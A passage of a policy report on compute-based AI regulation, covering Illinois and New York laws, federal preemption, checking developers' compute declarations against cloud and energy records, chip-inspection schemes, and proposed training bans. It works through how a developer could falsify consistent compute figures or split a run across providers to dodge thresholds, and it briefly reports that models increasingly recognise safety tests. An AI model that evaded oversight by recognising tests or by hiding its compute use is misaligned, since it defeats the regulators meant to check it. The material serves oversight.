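The office could perhaps ask for more information, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If it asked established developers to declare their planned runs, New York's requirement would be similar to the federal rule proposed in 2024. The requirement would still not cover a new company's first run, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when training starts. The Act also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

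### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The disclosure statement requirement and a ban on false statements take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the other duties, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports, take effect a year later.

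Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a company has until 90 days after becoming a large frontier developer or the start of 2028, whichever is later, to hire an auditor. A company that qualified by starting its first large run might therefore have an auditor before the run ended. The auditor would check whether the company was complying with the Act, and the audit could cover its security for unreleased weights.

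Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market, enough to make their rules a national standard in practice.

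### Federal attempts to override the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state acts. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure against state AI laws from a budget bill, and Republicans later dropped a plan to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise*, 2025).

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) notes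 that this power belongs to Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore already invalid.

The main threat to the state laws is a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, but not how people use it. It would have ruled out a new version of SB 1047, since everything that bill required before training concerned how a company builds a model.

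The bill they later introduced, the FRONTIER Act, is more specific. It would bar new state obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state rule on security or shutdown during training might fall outside these subjects, but a duty to declare planned training runs could well count as risk transparency.

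On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his own AI safety bill, objects to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of CCIA wants one consistent national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both views from a debate on 1 December.

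Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic control makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But the majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, so a federal law that protected stronger state rules would probably need Trump's signature.

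## Checking reports against cloud and data-centre records

The European and American rules all rely on developers to work out their own training compute and report it honestly. A regulator that wants to check may need to confirm a figure that a developer has declared, or to find a training run that nobody declared. It can compare the numbers declared for a run with each other and with outside records, but to find an undeclared run it has to start from the chips and the companies that control them.

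### Comparing the developer's own estimates

The easiest check is to ask the developer for both a hardware-based and a model-based estimate and compare the two. According to Erben and colleagues, honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, but a gap of more than a factor of ten is implausible and would be evidence of non-compliance. If the gap falls in between, the regulator can ask for the inputs to each formula. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act, which requires developers to document their compute, training time and energy use, and lets the Commission request the documents.

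This comparison can't catch a developer that lies consistently, because both estimates use the developer's own inputs. Suppose a dishonest company carried out a run identical to that of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and wanted to appear below the EU threshold. It could claim 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and 7.3 million chip-hours instead of 30.84 million. At 35% utilisation, the formulas would give:

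6 × (405 × 10^9) × (3.7 × 10^12) ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

(7.3 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 ≈ 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimates agree almost perfectly, and both are about a quarter of the true figure.

The regulator can make a third estimate from energy use. It divides the energy the run consumed by the power each chip draws to get the number of chip-hours, then puts that into the hardware formula. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the real run would have used about 43 gigawatt-hours and the false report would imply about 10. The company could falsify its energy figure too, so the check is much stronger if the reading comes from the electricity supplier or the owner of the building.

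Energy use is only a rough guide to training compute. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a chip's power consumption does not rise in proportion to the number of calculations it performs. Meters also record the power used by everything else in the building. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance, but a site's annual total would not show how much energy a ten-week training run used.

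Erben and colleagues also suggest using test scores to infer how much compute a model was trained with. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation. The regulator could do this without any confidential information, but it would often investigate companies that had only trained their models efficiently. Several of Anthropic's leading models of 2026 would look suspicious by this method.

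### What a cloud provider can see

When a developer rents chips, the provider has records of their use. Heim and colleagues studied what compute providers know about their customers, partly by interviewing six commercial providers. Providers must know which chips a customer used, how many and for how long in order to bill them. The customer can hardly alter these records. Providers also track power consumption and network traffic to keep their equipment working, and some track how busy each chip is.

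These records are often enough to recognise a large pre-training run. In 2024, such a run would typically have used tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network. The chips would have run at a fairly constant load, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and exchanging little with the internet. Serving a model to the public looks different because requests and answers constantly pass in and out.

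Software can learn to tell these workloads apart. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that commercial providers would do as well, because the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs and ten were reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones.

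Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to combine automated classification with questions to customers. A provider would first list which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model. Customers who wanted one would declare their planned use, and the provider would check the declaration against the pattern of use and follow up doubtful cases.

The patterns change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning, for example, involves so much text generation that its workload can resemble that of serving users. A customer could also disguise a training run by using the chips inefficiently, though this would be expensive when the run already costs tens of millions of dollars.

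#### From a bill to a ceiling

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer could have used by putting the billing records and an assumed utilisation into the hardware formula. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 H100s rented for 90 days at 34% utilisation:

60,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

(They present this as the cluster needed for a run of 10^26, but about 38,000 chips would be enough at the 16-bit speed used here.)

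The total covers everything the customer did with the chips, so it is a ceiling on any single run. The customer would receive the same bill in each of these cases:

| Use of the 90 days | Compute for the largest run | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| A 45-day run, followed by 45 days of serving users | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Three separate models, 30 days each | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No |

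The ceiling also depends on the assumed utilisation. If the customer achieved 45%, the total would be 2.1 × 10^26. For a true maximum, the provider has to assume 100%, which gives 4.6 × 10^26, or twice that if the customer used 8-bit numbers.

Providers can narrow their estimate of a customer's compute with hardware measurements, such as the chips' counts of executed instructions. But some of those instructions may belong to other jobs, and the provider does not know what the customer ran elsewhere. A high upper limit on the estimate is therefore only a reason to ask questions, but a low one is good evidence that the customer did not exceed the threshold on that provider's chips.

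This method can work before training starts because the provider often knows the number of chips and the rental period from the reservation. The provider can then calculate the ceiling and compare it with the developer's forecast. Heim and colleagues suggest that the law could go further and forbid providers to supply the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

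#### Identity checks on large customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar rules for companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into total operations and begin checking the customer before that total reached a threshold. It would collect proof of incorporation, the names of the directors and of the people who ultimately own or control the company, and a general description of the work. A regulator could then compare the list of large customers with the companies that had notified it.

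The checks would show who had the means to train a large model, but providers would find it hard to verify customers' stated plans. The scheme would also need enforcement. Egan and Heim recall that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Complying with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for frontier training should cost far less because it would cover only a few customers.

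The United States came close to adopting identity checks. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce Secretary.

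BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The identity checks rested on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so they could have survived the revocation of Biden's order, but the duty to report training runs came from Biden's order. Neither requirement would have revealed anything about American developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have filled that gap by requiring data-centre operators to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

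The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used export controls on chips to pursue customer checks. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for some chip exports to China. Under a broader rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this limit equals about 758 H100s.

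To show that it lacked this knowledge, an exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

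The limit is far below what a frontier run needs. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, so it does not require anyone to report a training run, and it does not cover data centres inside the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to give it the power to control such rentals.

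#### Cluster registers and satellites

A government can also look for the hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public announcements, their own monitoring and mandatory reports, such as those Biden's order required for clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Chip makers could also disclose large sales, which would help expose owners that had failed to register. The regulator could then ask every company with a large enough cluster whether it was planning a reportable run.

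Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. A cluster at the American threshold would have roughly 101,000 H100s and draw about 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI follows the construction of some of the largest sites using satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates their capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. Governments could do the same and also use electricity records that the public cannot see.

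This method suits the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP much better than the European one of 10^25. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, which would draw about 45 megawatts. A run of 10^25 needs a tenth as many chips, drawing about 4.5 megawatts, and these could fit unnoticed into an ordinary data centre. Even for the largest sites, a regulator can use an image of the roof to estimate roughly how much computing the building could do, but not to tell whether the chips are training a model. Erben and colleagues would reserve this monitoring for high-risk companies that a regulator suspects of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive.

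#### Reports from employees

Employees can expose a consistent lie that comparing estimates would miss. In the earlier example, the engineers who prepared the data would know that the company had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and those who ran the cluster would know the real chip-hours. Staff at a cloud provider might also notice a large run that the customer had described as something else. Erben and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, with guaranteed confidentiality and protection from retaliation for employees who give their names.

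The AI Act applies the EU's general directive on whistleblowers to people who report violations, and the Commission has its own reporting tool. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers or breaches of that law. A regulator can't rely on receiving such reports, especially before training starts, but the possibility of a report makes fraud riskier for a company. Falsifying both the data and hardware records would probably require several teams to stay silent.

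### Obstacles to using the records

Customer confidentiality is the easiest obstacle to deal with. Heim and colleagues reject direct access to code and data, and would limit providers to technical records that they mostly hold already. Providers could keep even these records private unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. As a result, a regulator would learn the approximate size of a run but not, for example, whether the developer had trained on biological data. Checking such details without exposing trade secrets would require hardware security features similar to those proposed for on-chip monitoring.

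Developers that own their data centres are a more serious problem. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own chips, and Google runs its own data centres, so in each case the same company would produce both the report and the records meant to verify it. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic rented computing power but had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. A provider with a stake in its customer's success has a reason to overlook a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Only inspections would regularly give a regulator evidence that had not passed through the company first.

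A developer could also split a run among several providers. If it divided the 90-day run described earlier among three of them, moving the partly trained model every 30 days, each provider would record about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the American threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total. At the rate in this example, a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in 57 days, so each provider could tell that its cluster was large enough for a reportable run.

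They also argue that splitting a run among providers is impractical. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so with a threshold just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. This argument holds only for runs far above the threshold. The run in the example would need just two providers. Someone would have to add up the providers' records to catch it. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other. They ask the government for guidance, but providers could avoid the problem by reporting separately to a regulator, which would add up the records.

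### Powers in force in December 2026

No government appears to require cloud providers to report large training runs as such. The EU has the strongest powers over developers, while the United States has more influence over the supply of chips.

| Evidence | Powers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers' estimates and documents | The European Commission can demand them and fine companies that give false information |
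| Cloud providers' records of training runs | The Commission's authority to demand them is unclear; the American proposal for foreign customers is not in force |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | The United States requires exporters to obtain them from some foreign data centres |
| Registers of large clusters | The American reporting duty ended in January 2025; the EU collects energy data from data centres |
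| Satellite images | Governments can buy or collect them without a special AI law |
| Employees' reports | The EU and California protect some whistleblowers |

The location of data centres would limit what the EU could do even with clearer powers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission can ask any developer that sells a model in the EU for its documents, but it would have to enforce European law abroad or obtain American cooperation to get records from a cloud company in Texas.

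Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which the developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof of its declared figure. This would need no new law and would work wherever the data centre was. It would help honest companies prove their estimates, and the Commission might use refusals to decide which of the others to investigate. It would not help the Commission find a company that had never sent a notice.

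## Chip monitoring and proposed limits on training runs

Preventing a training run is harder than finding out about it. A company that expects regulators to refuse a run has more reason to hide it than one that only has to report it. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after it ends, the owner already has the model and can copy it. The problem is worse between rival countries because a government could order its companies to lie. Neither side would rely on the other's declarations or on records from the other's cloud companies. Some researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the chips themselves.

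### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, describes a four-part scheme that an inspector could use to check a developer it does not trust. The scheme assumes that the developer will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply.

The first is a record on each chip. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (firmware) would briefly pause the chip and save a copy of that portion to the developer's own storage. It would also calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies it. Anyone with the weights can recalculate the hash, but the hash does not reveal the weights. The hash would stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing must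 be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load false weights just before a copy was made.

The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Training is nearly deterministic, so someone who followed the transcript exactly should get almost the same weights.

Inspectors would then choose chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer would have to produce a transcript that explains each hash. The inspectors would test whether the training described in the transcript leads to the hashed weights, for example by repeating short stretches between checkpoints. A genuine transcript also shows how much compute the run used and what data the model was trained on. If the developer cannot explain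 a hash, the inspectors have evidence of a hidden run.

Finally, governments would track chip sales so that inspectors had a full list of each developer's chips. Otherwise, inspectors could sample only the chips the developer chose to declare. Shavit considers tracking feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can get strong evidence from a small sample. Suppose that a tenth of a developer's chips took part in a hidden run and that each of them holds a record of it. An inspector who examines one chip at random has a 90% chance of missing the run. The probability of finding at least one of the chips involved is:

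P = 1 − (1 − q)^s

Here q is the share of chips that took part and s is the number of chips inspected. With q = 0.1 and s = 44:

P = 1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99

Inspecting 44 chips gives a 99% chance of detection, whether the developer owns 10,000 chips or a million. The share of chips used in the run matters much more. If only 1% were used, inspectors would need to check 459 chips for the same chance of detection, and if 0.1% were used, they would need to check about 4,600.

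Some chips in a run will have no record of it, because the firmware saves records at random. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average. A chip that spent 30 days on the run then has a 95% chance of holding at least one record, which raises the required sample from 44 chips to 47. If it spent ten days, the chance falls to 63% and the sample rises to 71.

A run that might use a large share of one developer's chips would still use only a tiny share of the world's. Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end. With ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, they would have to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International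 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

These figures are for detecting runs over the limit, and preventing such runs would take more inspection. A record saved before a run passed the limit is not evidence of a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors would have to look for runs a fraction of the limit's size and sample continuously. They would also have to be quick, because a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 could pass 10^25 FLOP between monthly visits. The scheme would prevent runs mostly by convincing developers they would be caught.

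### What existed by late 2026

Some of the technology is already common. Manufacturers can make chips that run only firmware they have signed, and Nvidia has used such a mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But no manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip that keeps records of weights for inspectors, and no government has a complete register of chips.

Other parts still needed research when Shavit wrote. Inspectors would need reliable tests for forged transcripts, preferably without exposing the developer's data. They would also need to distinguish training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until they can, some chips have to be exempt, and inspectors can verify compliance only on the rest. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Even on newer ones, an owner with unlimited physical access could eventually defeat the protections,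 so the scheme includes in-person inspections.

A 2024 estimate put the time needed to develop chip-monitoring mechanisms strong enough to use between states at two to five years, with weaker versions possible within months. More than a year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reviewed the state of chip monitoring in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, which had also commented on the proposed American reporting rule. They knew of no significant progress and thought that two to five more years was still the best estimate. Manufacturers would then need time to produce the new chips or adapt old ones.

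American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Such a check could expose smuggling and would help with the last part of Shavit's scheme, but it would not show whether a chip was training a model. The export rule of November 2026 concerns who uses a foreign data centre, and it also does not require any record of what the chips compute.

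A government that wanted to verify a ban in 2026 would therefore have had to rely on people inside the data centres, as MIRI's proposal does.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define in their draft agreement as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that a halt may have to last decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

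The draft sorts training runs by compute:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, each run needs approval in advance.
- Up to 10^22 FLOP, developers can train without approval or monitoring.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, including further training of models that existed when the agreement began. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Governments could not recall those weights, but they could try to stop people from making the models much more capable.

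The ban is far stricter than any existing threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the permitted training compute, and Meta's cluster would have reached the limit in less than two days.

For a run in the monitored range, the government responsible would have to report the estimated compute before training and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be present at the data centre, and training could not start until both sides had approved it in writing. Either side could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods from an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

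These terms depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, open to inspection. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Smaller groups of chips might have to move, and their owners would use them remotely. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and obtain approval before transferring chips.

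The cluster limit makes it slow to break the rules with undeclared hardware. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. A secret project could still try to combine many small groups of chips, so the draft forbids this and relies on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect it.

The technical body could also allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto an exception.

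### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a domestic bill that would combine a temporary pause based on compute with permanent bans based on what a system can do. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, both versions (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) went to committees, and neither has become law.

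The House bill's pause would cover "advanced" AI, generally defined as a system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.

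The table compares what the two proposals would stop in advance.

| Planned training | MIRI's draft agreement | The bill's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Not covered |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval | Not covered |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Banned without an exception | Not covered |
| 10^25 FLOP or more | Banned without an exception | Banned until the new rules exist |
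| Further training of an existing model | Needs approval above 10^22; banned above 10^23 | Banned in any amount if the model is covered |

The last row shows a drawback of the pause. Unless the final text made an exception, a developer could not retrain a released model even to fix a safety flaw.

Compute estimates would also matter much more than under a reporting law, because people who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. A cautious developer might plan no run above about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, to allow for the usual 1.4-fold gap between the two standard estimates.

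One of the bill's permanent bans covers superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that exceed them. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity.

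The other ban covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. An inspector can establish these traits only by testing a model, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to a planned run. However, a company whose current model already had one of the traits would have good reason to expect a larger successor to have it too.

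Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models already in use. This is a serious drafting problem if the sponsors want to stop only future systems, because a company could break the law just by keeping a model it had finished years earlier.

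Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a bill might attract some Republicans, but it would raise the same difficulty. Lawmakers would have to define the banned ability, and a regulator would have to decide before training whether a model was likely to develop it.

### Whether a ban should depend on compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but they propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Measuring in advance matters more for a ban than for a reporting requirement, because a late report can still be useful, but once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without being detected and run them on ordinary hardware.

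The same uncertainty makes any particular limit hard to defend. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They regard the gap as a buffer against better methods. But they also assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, so by August 2026 a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 with a run at the limit. After three years, the limit would have to be about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the ban to be equally strict. The permitted cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers.

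The draft has two responses. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Governments would also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary, and on their assumptions they are right, because a compute limit alone would only delay the models it was meant to prevent. The ban also makes the agreement far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to interview researchers and monitor their work as well as count chips.

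A low limit would affect ordinary research even without the ban on methods. At the rental price used by Heim and Koessler, a run of 10^22 FLOP on H100s costs about $13,000, which many university groups could afford. Meta's largest scaling experiments for Llama 3.1 were about this size. Under the draft, anyone who went slightly above that amount would need American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body could presume approval for harmless types of run, but someone would still have to decide which types are harmless.

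Companies and governments would object to the loss of secrecy. Shavit's scheme is meant to keep a developer's data and weights private, but its methods for doing so are unfinished. The MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to the code and data and forbid them to remove storage devices from the site, but they could still remember a rival's training method. The arrangement would be especially hard for countries other than the United States and China to accept, since a French laboratory, for example, would need permission from Washington and Beijing to train a medium-sized model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring for authoritarian purposes, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power much more.

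A ban in one country needs no foreign inspectors, but it leaves foreign competitors free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would tell the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements. In the same week, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall.

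Waiting is also risky if the dangerous step is close. Scher and colleagues designed their limits assuming that existing models could not substantially automate AI research. If the models could, inspectors would have to control how people used them as well as how people trained them. That assumption looked doubtful a year later. According to Reason, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

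## Leading models of 2026 trained below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who made the disclosure, said outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, so a model can be among the best in the world and still fall outside their laws on frontier models.

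The disclosure gives no totals for individual models. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Even a law that counted every stage of training would therefore miss these models. The disclosure says "most", however, so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, replied to the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

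Nesov's own figures show how outsiders can go wrong. He had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training data for each one. After the disclosure, he guessed that they might have 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. The model-based formula gives these totals for the two sets of guesses:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

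6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Both sets were plausible, but one put the models above the American threshold and the other put them below it. An error in the number of parameters affects the compute estimate twice, because he assumes that a larger model is also trained on more data.

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. A regulator that relied on public estimates to decide which companies had to notify it would have made the same mistake.

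### What a threshold of 10^26 leaves out

California's law gives some duties to a company as a whole and others only for particular models. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer and needs a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic would not have to publish this report for a model below the threshold, or send the state summaries of the risks from using that model internally, even if the model were better than its competitors' largest ones.

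This gap has had little practical effect for Anthropic so far, because the company also publishes system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, for its smaller models. The cards also give some evidence on whether size is a good guide to danger. IT之家 lists the models' scores on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The larger models appeared better behaved, so a law that covered only Fable would have missed the models with the worst scores. However, Kaplan warns that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A larger model can also do more damage when it misbehaves.

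The gap would matter more for a company whose models all fell below 10^26. Such a company would not be a frontier developer, so California could not require it to publish a framework or report incidents, however capable its models were. Until 2026 this concern was mostly theoretical, because lawmakers could assume that nobody would reach the frontier without a run above 10^26, but Anthropic's disclosure makes that assumption hard to defend.

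The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still covers most of these models. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, "a few tens of millions of dollars" would buy several times that much compute, so even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, whereas California's law gives regulators no such power.

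California may change its approach. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much testing a small company needs, and some measure of scale could help. But whether a model was trained with more or less than 10^26 operations would matter less if the baseline standards applied either way.

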